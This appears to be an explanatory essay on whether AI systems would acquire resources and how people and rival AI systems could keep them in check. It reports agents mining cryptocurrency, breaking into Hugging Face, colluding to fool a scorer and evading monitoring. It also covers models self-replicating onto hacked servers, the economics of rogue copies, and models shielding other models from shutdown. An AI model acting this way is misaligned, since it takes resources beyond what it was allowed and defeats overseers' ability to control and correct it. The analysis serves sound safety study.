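Physical limits are the easiest to apply, because they work whatever the AI system tries to do. A manufacturer can cap a robot's speed and force in a separate safety circuit that the AI system cannot change. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A 15-kilogram robot dog therefore carries 7.5 joules at 1 metre per second and 67.5 joules at 3 metres per second, so a modest speed limit prevents much of the harm from a collision. Fences and short cables also work. These limits make the robot slower and less useful, and limits on force don't prevent actions that need little force, such as opening a valve. For those, engineers can fit an interlock, a device that physically blocks the valve whenever opening it would be dangerous.

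A manual override lets someone nearby stop the machine. During Project Fetch, the team using Claude told its robot to walk at 1 metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it did any damage. The switch should cut power directly to the motors, since faulty software may not respond to a stop command. This works well for a small robot in a room full of people, but badly for a warehouse of 1,000 robots at night or for a drone in flight, which would fall on whatever is below it.

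Governments could also license remote control of robots. Anyone who commands many robots, or especially dangerous ones, would have to register, and robots would obey only commands signed with a registered operator's key. The US Federal Aviation Administration already requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position in flight, but this only identifies a drone and does not stop it. Licensing would be easiest for new robots from large manufacturers, such as the Chinese company Unitree, which has about 40% of the world market for four-legged robots. Drones would be much harder to cover, because small workshops can build them. Ukraine's drone production began in such workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year. Most older industrial robots probably cannot check a signature.

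Human approval for every action soon becomes unmanageable. If 1,000 agents each take 100 physical actions a day and each review takes 30 seconds, checking them all would require 104 reviewers working eight-hour days. If reviewers checked only irreversible actions, such as releasing a chemical or cutting a pipe, and these made up 1% of the total, one reviewer could almost keep up. People would have to list the irreversible actions in advance, because an AI system that classified its own actions could avoid review by calling them harmless. Reviewers may also approve actions they don't understand, particularly when nearly every request is routine.

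For hired people, the nearest equivalent to these devices is control over payment. A bank or hiring website could require a named person or company to take legal responsibility for each job an AI agent offers, and to approve large or unusual jobs before any money moves. The website could also tell workers that an AI system is hiring them, which would give them a reason to ask what the job is for. An agent that pretended to be human would evade both rules unless the website checked its customers' identities.

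## Have AI systems acquired resources that nobody gave them?

AI agents have taken computing power, data and access without permission in at least two well-documented cases. In one, an agent in training used its developer's chips to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither case shows an AI system seeking resources for their own sake, but taking them for another purpose can do just as much damage.

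### Why almost any goal favours more resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to improve itself, because a better version would achieve more. As it improves, it will tend to turn vague goals into a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and to choose the action with the highest expected score. Such a system would protect itself and its utility function, gather resources, and use them efficiently. For example, a chess program with more chips can examine more moves, so even the goal of winning at chess gives it a reason to get more.

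Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He explains why resources are useful, but not whether the benefits of acquiring them outweigh the drawbacks. A chess program that already wins every game gains nothing from another chip, and it may get switched off if it steals one.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Suppose an agent can either finish project A with the chips it has, or get more chips and then choose between projects B, C and D.

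```
start ──── use present chips ──── A
   │
   └────── get more chips ───┬─── B
                             ├─── C
                             └─── D
```

A reward function gives each project a number, and the agent takes the branch that leads to the project with the highest number. There are 24 ways to rank four projects. Project A comes first in 6 of them and one of the other three comes first in 18, so getting more chips is the best choice in three quarters of the rankings.

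The theorem does not require every ranking to be equally likely. Swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D turns any reward function that favours A into one that favours getting the chips, so three reward functions favour the chips for every one that favours A. Informally, a choice that keeps more outcomes within reach than another is better under most reward functions, if the outcomes are otherwise alike.

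This assumes that the agent loses nothing by getting the chips first. Suppose instead that it has to steal them, succeeds with probability g, and gets nothing if it fails. If each project's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three is worth 3/4 on average, and the share of reward functions for which theft is the better choice is

P = 3g/4

Theft is better for 68% of reward functions when it has a 90% chance of success, but for only 45% when the chance is 60%. Decent security could therefore reverse the tendency to favor theft in this small example, although a very capable agent would have a high chance of success.

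Turner and colleagues also show that an action leading to more power can be less likely to be the best one. They measure a position's power by roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. In one of their examples, the action less likely to be best leads to a position with a power of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the alternative.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he asked what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's desires and having more options later, but no separate bias towards acquiring resources. In the tree above, more chips lead to more options only by assumption. Buying chips might also use up money that the agent needs for other projects.

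We can infer little directly about trained models from these results, because "most reward functions" is a count of possible goals, and developers do not pick goals at random. They can, for instance, reward a model for staying within a budget. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem to many agents that choose imperfectly, as long as changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. But Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will seek power only "insofar as" they optimise the reward function used in their training. A model might instead learn habits that earned rewards in training and repeat them where they no longer help.

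### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report by Weixun Wang and colleagues, describes an incident during the training of ROME, a coding agent from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME was undergoing reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted to favour behaviour that earned a reward. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations.

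The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times in several training runs. The team then compared the alerts with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They also found in the agent's logs that it had started the activity itself. It had diverted training chips to mining cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised remote-access connection to an outside computer.

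Nobody had prompted ROME to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. Wang and colleagues call the events "instrumental side effects" of learning to use tools, a slightly odd description since the mining did not help with the tasks. Their account does not say how many chips were involved, how long the mining lasted, or who would have received the money, and it does not quote the agent's reasoning. ROME may have been trying to earn money or trying out commands it had seen in its training text.

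The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can divert computing power without instructions, but it does little to show that the agent had any use for the proceeds. ROME was smaller and weaker than the leading models of its time, so this behaviour does not require exceptional ability. In response, the team created training tasks with hidden temptations to breach security, along with examples of an agent completing them safely.

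### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone and without open internet access. Most of the agents later involved in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test.

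METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another through a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The table combines METR's findings with those in OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026.

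| Resource | What the agents obtained |
|---|---|
| Access rights | Login credentials of Hugging Face users and of the company itself; administrator-level control of one group of servers |
| Computing | The ability to run code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and in a sandbox that another organisation rented from the cloud provider Modal |
| Data | Four private code repositories, parts of private datasets, and some internal records |
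| Storage | A stranger's account on another hosting service |
| Other agents' work | Hundreds of agents that took on assignments from one another |

The last item was valuable because each agent had a limited computing budget for its task. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing. The agent that started the message board handed its work to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget.

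OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run but decided to let the run continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the software store, and staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They fixed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes such events as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

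The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, after a separate alert on 19 July.

### Did the agents want resources or a passing score?

OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tasks, and the pattern of participation supports this. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and many of those were probably impossible. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with more computing budget to keep trying were also more likely to join the board.

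To pass, an agent had to submit a piece of text, called a flag, meant to prove that it had broken into a test program. The agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions to the tasks, but both motives concern the test. No such scorer existed, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

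An important organiser on the board also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the test, which suggests that the organiser did not value access for its own sake.

But the agents collected things that would be useful for many purposes. They built shared tools, found more convenient ways to reach the internet, and gained administrator rights. Many joined the attack because they expected it to help the group's research on cheating and because they tended to help other agents. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

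Omohundro argued that a system with an ordinary goal will take resources when they seem useful, whether or not it wants them for their own sake. That is what happened here, so a "by-product of the task" can also be resource-seeking. The incident does not show that the system would still want resources after the task ended.

It may also have involved a learned habit. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found cases in which agents had received rewards after breaking into off-limits parts of their environment. Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses an earlier METR study, gives a similar explanation, that developers reward models for solving problems aggressively by whatever means they can find. A model with this habit might take access it has no use for, and something similar could explain ROME's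 mining.

If AI agents have a habit of breaking into infrastructure, developers can probably weaken it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this tendency fell more than 100-fold when agents ran with the instructions and software that the company uses in its products. These are OpenAI's own results, and ExploitGym with its safeguards off was an unusual setting. Even at less than 1% of the earlier rate, many agents could still break into infrastructure if enough of them were running.

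METR's evidence has limits too. Its team had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. METR warns that this model made mistakes, tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and had taken part in the incident. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

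The attack also shows that controlling the compute agents run on does not guarantee control of the access they have gained. The agents ran on OpenAI's chips. A large group of them suddenly stopped on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and the attack faded. But on 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found secret keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control of the software store. OpenAI then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuild part of its systems.

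### Can a model copy itself onto a stolen computer?

An agent that moved to hardware outside its developer's control would be much harder to stop. To move, it would have to get hold of a computer, copy its weights there, start the copy, and keep it running. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures these skills separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

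If the tries are independent, a success rate of only about 7% per try is enough for a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. An agent would also need to complete every step in turn, and one that succeeded half the time at each of four steps would complete all four only 6% of the time. By December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of the skills were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments".

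Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a vulnerable server, copy a model to it, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Like the researchers' own analysis, the second column below leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task. The third column counts refusals as failures.

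| Agent's model | Success, without refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, instead. The Qwen models copied themselves, and the smaller one needed only a single A100, a chip older than the H100. Breaking in was usually easier than copying. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another small model, gained full control of the target in 81% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 13%.

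The copies could then attack other servers and copy themselves again. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction and copied itself from a server in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and then to India, with each copy attacking the next server. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. But such chains were unreliable. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, so a chain with one try at each stage would complete all three about once in 1,000 times.

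An agent could try many targets, of course. If s is the chance of success per target and k is the number of targets that a copy can attack before someone removes it, each copy produces

R = s × k

new copies on average, and the population grows if R is greater than 1. At a success rate of 33%, a copy would have to attack just over three servers before its removal, and at 19%, just over five.

Both numbers would be lower on real servers. Each target in the experiment had one easy weakness and no defences, and the researchers made sure it had enough computing power to run the model. On the internet, an agent would have to find such machines among many that are secure or lack suitable chips, and the owners might notice a large download or an unexpectedly busy chip.

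The agents were also following instructions, so these success rates measure ability, not inclination. Air and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had to keep a service running under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a tougher version, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the agent's services to free computing power. Such tests are hard to interpret, because starting extra copies of an overloaded service is normal engineering. An agent that made copies after being told not to would be clearer evidence of inclination.

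Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but no longer does, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that cannot delay a release. The rise from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart makes these changes look premature, even if the test was easy.

### Could runaway copies pay for themselves?

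In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn or steal money, use it to run more copies of themselves, and hide those copies from the authorities to avoid shutdown. How far the agents could spread depends on what a copy costs, what it can earn, and how quickly people can remove it.

In 2024, the first obstacle was getting a good model's weights, but this is now much easier for anyone satisfied with an open-weight model. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first server, although nobody had suggested it.

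A recent rental deal gives a rough upper limit on the cost of running copies of a model. If Anthropic pays $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, it pays at most about $5.70 an hour for each of Colossus 1's 300,000 H100 equivalents. Running a small model on one such chip would then cost up to $50,000 a year. If a Blackwell chip costs three times as much as an H100, a hundred Blackwells would cost about $15 million a year. They could run 5,000 coding agents using a stronger model like Kimi K2.6, at around $3,000 a year per agent.

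For a worker, $3,000 a year is very little: a person paid $30 an hour earns it in 100 hours. If an agent could earn more than that after other expenses, its group could afford to grow; otherwise it would shrink. A small operator might pay more than Anthropic, particularly as AI companies are competing for the same chips, and would have to pass the provider's identity checks.

Earnings are the most uncertain part. The shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's office lost money even with a legal owner, a bank account and helpful staff. Runaway agents would have to compete with law-abiding agents that used the same models. If $3,000 of computing could do a job, customers would soon stop paying much more than that for it, and most would prefer a supplier they could sue. This would push runaway agents towards fraud and theft, where they would have no honest competitors driving down prices. Cryptocurrency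 mining would probably not help them much, because it generally earns far less than the rent of a data-centre chip. It is profitable when someone else pays for the computing, as Alibaba did for ROME.

An agent that used stolen chips would not need to earn money to pay for them, and it might not have to look far to find them. METR has more recently considered "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, in which an agent would secretly use its developer's own hardware. Such an agent would already be close to the weights and the chips, and the developer would pay for both. It would also be easier to stop, since one company could cut off all of its computing.

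Copies spread across many owners' machines would be harder to remove, because people would have to find every one. Suppose a clean-up removed 99% of 1,000 copies. If the remaining ten doubled every week, there would be 1,000 again in less than seven weeks. Each copy in Palisade's chain took less than an hour to make the next, so how fast the copies multiplied would depend mostly on how many vulnerable machines with suitable chips they could find.

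The incidents so far suggest that people would notice a large population of AI copies but might be slow to understand it. Firewall and monitoring alerts exposed both ROME and the OpenAI agents, yet Alibaba's researchers first suspected an ordinary intrusion, and OpenAI allowed its tests to continue after the June alert. The OpenAI agents made little effort to hide from people. They tried to alter the records of their actions, but in the cases METR examined they did so to fool the automated scorer. Copies trying to survive would have a reason to use fewer chips and send less traffic, which would make them harder to find but also slow their growth.

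## Would rival AI systems keep one another in check?

Another AI system might have understood the alerts at Alibaba and OpenAI sooner than the staff did, because AI systems can read logs much faster than people. AI systems could keep one another in check if they stay roughly equal in strength, have different flaws, and depend on resources that people control. Unequal growth or fear of a stronger rival could end the arrangement. So could collusion, in which the systems cooperate at others' expense instead of checking one another.

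### Paying AI systems to expose one another

David Brin bases his proposal in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023) on human history, arguing that powerful people have always found ways around moral codes and laws. He says that competition under rules, in markets, courts, science and elections, restrained them, though imperfectly. A lawyer, for example, has every reason to look for holes in an opposing lawyer's case.

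Brin thinks most people imagine advanced AI as the property of a few companies and states, as software that copies itself everywhere, or as one all-powerful machine. These remind him of feudalism, chaos and despotism, and none of them includes rivals who could hold one another to account. He would instead encourage AI systems to become "discretely defined, separated individuals of relatively equal competitive strength". Each would have a registered identity, so others could tell which system had done what. A system that exposed another's misconduct would earn more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources.

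If one of five comparable systems from five developers secretly started using a hospital's servers for its own purposes, the other four could each earn a large block of chips by proving it. The offender would have to fool four observers as capable as itself. If all five systems became ten times better, the observers would improve as much as the offender, but human inspectors would not. Lawmakers also wouldn't have to foresee every kind of misconduct, because the observers could report anything that looked harmful and people could judge it afterwards. Customers and other AI systems could immediately refuse to deal with the offender, which Brin expects to work faster than regulation.

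The rewards would need careful design, because a system that earns chips by accusing others has a reason to accuse innocent ones. Let R be the reward for an accusation that proves correct, F the fine for one that fails, and q the chance that it succeeds. Accusing a rival pays if qR is greater than (1 − q)F, which means

q > F / (R + F)

If the fine for a false accusation is three times the reward for a correct one, a system gains on average by accusing a rival only when it is more than 75% sure. That would discourage false accusations, but also early warnings based on partial evidence. Someone must also judge whether each accusation is true. Brin declines to design the courts that would do this, and human judges might not understand the evidence.

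The scheme also requires someone other than the AI systems to control the chips, because extra compute is no reward for a system that can take compute freely. Brin's rival systems could therefore help people keep control of resources, but could not replace that control.

Ownership also makes it harder for AI systems to keep one another in check. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) writes that AI systems cannot be true rivals while a corporation or government controls them. Companies control all of today's leading systems. If OpenAI's model caught Anthropic's model doing something wrong, the two companies could settle the matter privately. If a company's model caught another copy of itself, the company might prefer to say nothing.

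### Many specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a few powerful agents. He looks at how developers produce AI systems and what tasks the systems perform, whereas studies of superintelligence usually picture a mind pursuing a goal. One service might design circuits and another might test the designs, each with a bounded task and bounded resources. Together, the services could outperform people at almost everything, including AI research, without any of them having a long-term plan of its own.

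At the packing company, one service could draft an order for the bracket, a second could check the price, and a third could control the milling machine, so no single service would control both the money and the machine. Drexler also argues that collusion among such systems is fragile under conditions that developers could easily create. For example, a service that keeps no memory between tasks cannot return a favour, so a service checking its work has less to gain from overlooking mistakes.

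It is unclear whether the market would produce many small services or a few large ones. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, compares this with ordinary markets, where people trust many small suppliers more than a few big firms that can coordinate in private. So far, developers have mostly sold general models that take on different roles when given different instructions, which means a hundred services may all be copies of one model.

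Critics add that a service able to do open-ended AI research might need so much planning ability that it would be as dangerous as the agent it was meant to replace. That may be right for the most demanding services, but permissions are still much easier to divide among services than intelligence is. For example, the company can deny the price-checking service access to the milling machine, however intelligent the model behind it is.

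### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that AI systems would behave better if they had something to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. The argument concerns peace between AI systems and people, but much of it also applies to rival AI systems.

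The argument starts from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer will want to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, so the first system has a reason to resist. The table shows illustrative payoffs, with the human side's listed first.

| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
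| People leave the AI system alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Attacking yields 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but they then end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and then make another deal like it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized.

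They leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than immediate ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before trade wins. This is too optimistic. If trade continues after each exchange with probability δ, its expected value is

V = 3 / (1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if the chance of trade ending is below 0.06% per exchange. At one exchange a day, that limit is about 20% a year. If the risk is any higher, trade never becomes worth more than attack, however patient the two sides are. The payoffs are invented, but current AI systems do face this problem, because developers often replace a model within months and a system that expects to be switched off soon has little reason to protect its trading relationships.

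Even when trade is worth more than fighting, peace lasts only if each side expects the other to keep it. A side that expects an attack still does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein believe giving AI systems legal rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

People would also need something to sell. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can either design 10 drugs or repair 20 servers, while a technician can repair two servers. Hiring the technician for an hour frees six minutes of the system's time, enough to design one more drug. The system gains from the deal even though it is ten times faster at repairs. Economists call this comparative advantage. The gain could disappear if the technician's food and heating used energy that the system valued more than the repairs. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and also that a system powerful enough to defeat humanity while losing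 almost nothing would have little reason to trade.

There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence may not apply to AI systems, which, unlike the groups in those conflicts, might be able to copy themselves or double their strength within months.

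Letting AI systems own property would also make it possible to punish them, since a court could fine one that broke the rules. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from spending their wealth on weapons or political influence. Without such limits, an AI system that traded successfully could keep buying chips until it no longer needed anyone else's cooperation.

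### Would the rivals stay equal?

Suppose that two AI systems start with 60% and 40% of the available compute. The leader's compute doubles every four months and its rival's every five. After t months, the ratio between them is

(60 × 2^(t/4)) / (40 × 2^(t/5)) = 1.5 × 2^(t/20)

| Months | Leader's compute divided by rival's | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 6 | 86% |
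| 60 | 12 | 92% |

The rival keeps growing, and after five years it has 4,096 times as much compute as it began with, but only 8% of the total. Compute grows faster in this example than in the real market, where the stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If the leader's compute doubled every eight months and the rival's every ten, the leader would take twice as long to reach each share.

With more rivals, a faster-growing system would take longer to match the rest combined. If five systems began with equal resources, and one doubled its resources every four months while the others doubled theirs every five, the leader would take 40 months to match the other four combined. Until then, the four could outweigh it if they acted together.

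Several things could slow the leader down. Everyone buys chips from the same few factories, so a leader can grow much faster than the market only by outbidding its rivals. Chip makers and cloud providers have some reason to keep several customers, because a single customer could dictate prices. Rivals can also copy good ideas, as open-weight developers have done to stay within about nine months of the best closed models. Extra compute may bring diminishing returns, so that a system with three times the chips would be less than three times as effective. None of this guarantees a balance, and a leader could use its advantage to develop better chips or algorithms and grow faster still.

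An authority could also preserve the balance deliberately. After one month in the example, the leader has about 71 units of compute and its rival 46. Moving one unit from the leader to the rival restores the 60–40 split. This transfer would be fairly small, about 9% of the compute the leader gained that month, but the authority would have to take it every month from the most powerful system in the world.

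Brin's rewards could make the imbalance worse. If the strongest system catches the most offenders, it also wins the most processing power. Brin would deal with this by letting systems that grow large and behave well reproduce by splitting into smaller ones. That would help only if the parts competed. Two halves of one system would start with the same weights and goals, and might keep working together.

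### Why a weakening rival might strike first

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave an influential explanation of why two sides sometimes fight instead of making a deal, even though war destroys things they both want. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this explanation to AI.

Two parties, A and B, are disputing a stock of resources. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both prefer peace if A's share lies between

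p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If A has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, any deal that gives A between 40% and 60% is better for both sides than war. The width of this range always equals the fraction that war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Deals can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 65% chance, each demands at least 52% of the resources, and the demands add up to more than 100%. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI systems, because AI abilities are hard to measure, the two have never fought a war, and both would have reasons to bluff. Rival AI systems might have less trouble measuring one another's abilities, but they could bluff too.

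The other reason is that a party may not trust its opponent to keep a deal. If a party expects to weaken, its opponent can demand better terms later, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons.

The speed of the change matters a great deal. Suppose the two systems in the growth example dispute a source of income that will last five years. A war would destroy a fifth of the income, and the winner would take the rest. The weaker system's chance of winning equals its share of compute, now 40%. If it fights immediately, it can expect 0.4 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.6 years' worth of income.

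In the first case, a sudden breakthrough by the leader cuts the weaker system's share to 8% within a year. The weaker system could then expect only 0.08 × 0.8 × 4, or about 0.26 years' worth of income, from a war over the remaining four years, so the leader would have no reason to give it more. Even if the leader offered all of the first year's income to keep the peace, the weaker system would get only 1.26 years' worth in total, so it does better by attacking now. The leader might promise more, but nothing would make it keep the promise.

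If the shares change at the gradual rate in the table, the weaker system still has about 30% after one year. It could then expect to gain nearly one year's worth of income by fighting for the remaining income, so the leader would have to keep offering it about that much. In this case, giving it around 62% of the first year's income is enough to prevent war. Goldstein likewise reports Fearon's later finding that rational parties can often avoid war by bargaining when power changes gradually. Sudden changes are more dangerous, and Goldstein expects AI to produce them, because new abilities can appear abruptly and AI systems may speed up AI research.

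Some deals are difficult because the deal itself would change the balance of power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that would give a military advantage to whichever side held it. Chips are similar, because an AI system that gave some to a rival to settle one dispute would be weaker in the next. An off-switch is an even clearer case, since an AI system that accepted one would have a poor bargaining position from then on.

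Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better and capping how fast they increase. Both measures would also help among rival AI systems, and controlling new chips could be a way to enforce the cap. If every system's growth were limited, a weaker system would have less reason to fear the future, provided it believed the leader was obeying the limits.

### Would AI systems combine against people?

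Peace among AI systems might not protect people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI systems could respect one another's property while ignoring ours. Two of them might agree never to take each other's resources without a trade, but they wouldn't need to treat most of the Earth as human property if people couldn't defend it.

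Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system could rob people without losing the trust of other AI systems, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. They also compare human property rights in a world of superintelligence to laws that put mice in charge of a city. The city's human residents would predictably take over, though it is hard to predict when or how.

AI systems may also have ways of building trust that people lack. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could inspect one another's minds for dishonesty, redesign themselves so that others could understand them, or jointly build a new system to represent them all. People could not judge whether that system's design was fair to them. The same methods would solve many of Fearon's problems, because systems that could verify each other's strength and promises would rarely need to fight. But whatever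 makes war between AI systems less likely could also make it easier for them to collude.

The hen and mouse comparisons depend on people having almost no power left. That may be the case with the superintelligent systems that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, but today people own the chips, run the power stations and do nearly all the repairs. A group of AI systems that ignored human property would lose the chips, electricity and repairs that people provide. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could strengthen their position with a device that would cripple production of advanced chips in an emergency. Using it might hurt AI systems much more than people, although an accident or a false alarm would be extremely expensive. Mind inspection is also still hypothetical. Developers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's weights whether it is honest, and a system that handed over its weights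 for testing would have to prove that it was running them.

Brin rejects the assumption that AI systems would naturally join forces. A reader's comment under his 2023 post quotes him as "appalled" that so many people take a merger for granted. He suspects they are imagining what they would do themselves. That guess about his critics' psychology doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for cooperation, which don't depend on human instincts. His better argument is that AI systems can do well without merging. If members of a conspiracy gain more by betraying it than by belonging to it, they have a reason to stay separate and report it.

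A large conspiracy is likely to be exposed if its members decide independently whether to report it. If each of n members has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for ten members and 0.6% for a hundred. But copies of one model in the same situation may all make the same decision. If they always do, the chance that nobody reports it is 95%, no matter how many copies there are.

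### Why similar training makes rivals less independent

Systems from different companies have a lot in common, though they are not copies. Their developers train them on much of the same text from the internet and use similar methods to reward good answers. Some developers train new models partly on the output of existing ones, which can pass on mistakes and habits. Many competing products use the same model.

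Shared weaknesses make mutual checking less useful, because a trick that fools one model might also fool its rivals. If two monitoring systems each miss 10% of misconduct and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1% of incidents. That share rises to 5.5% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if they have exactly the same blind spots, in which case the second monitor adds nothing.

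Training can also make systems more willing to cooperate with one another, as it probably did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In experiments, models often report another agent's misconduct when they are instructed to do so and the evidence is clear. But in other tests, some models have given another model a score it didn't deserve or interfered with its shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. Models may also judge text more favourably when they wrote it themselves. The model that METR used to read the records of the Hugging Face attack tended to adopt the attackers' point of view.

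Most of these experiments put models in artificial situations, and a model that protects another may be imitating stories about loyal robots, or may have learned that deleting things is usually harmful. The reason makes little difference to anyone relying on that model as a monitor. The tests are weaker evidence about Brin's scheme, because the models usually gained nothing by reporting. Rewards might make models report more often, but might also teach them to look for whatever pleases the judge.

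To make rivals more independent, a regulator could require monitors to come from a different developer, be trained on different data and have no private channel to the systems they watch. It could also plant fake misconduct to find out which monitors report it. This would be especially useful against collusion, because a system could not be sure that another system's invitation to collude was genuine. However, a very capable system might learn to recognise the fakes.

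### Are many systems safer than one?

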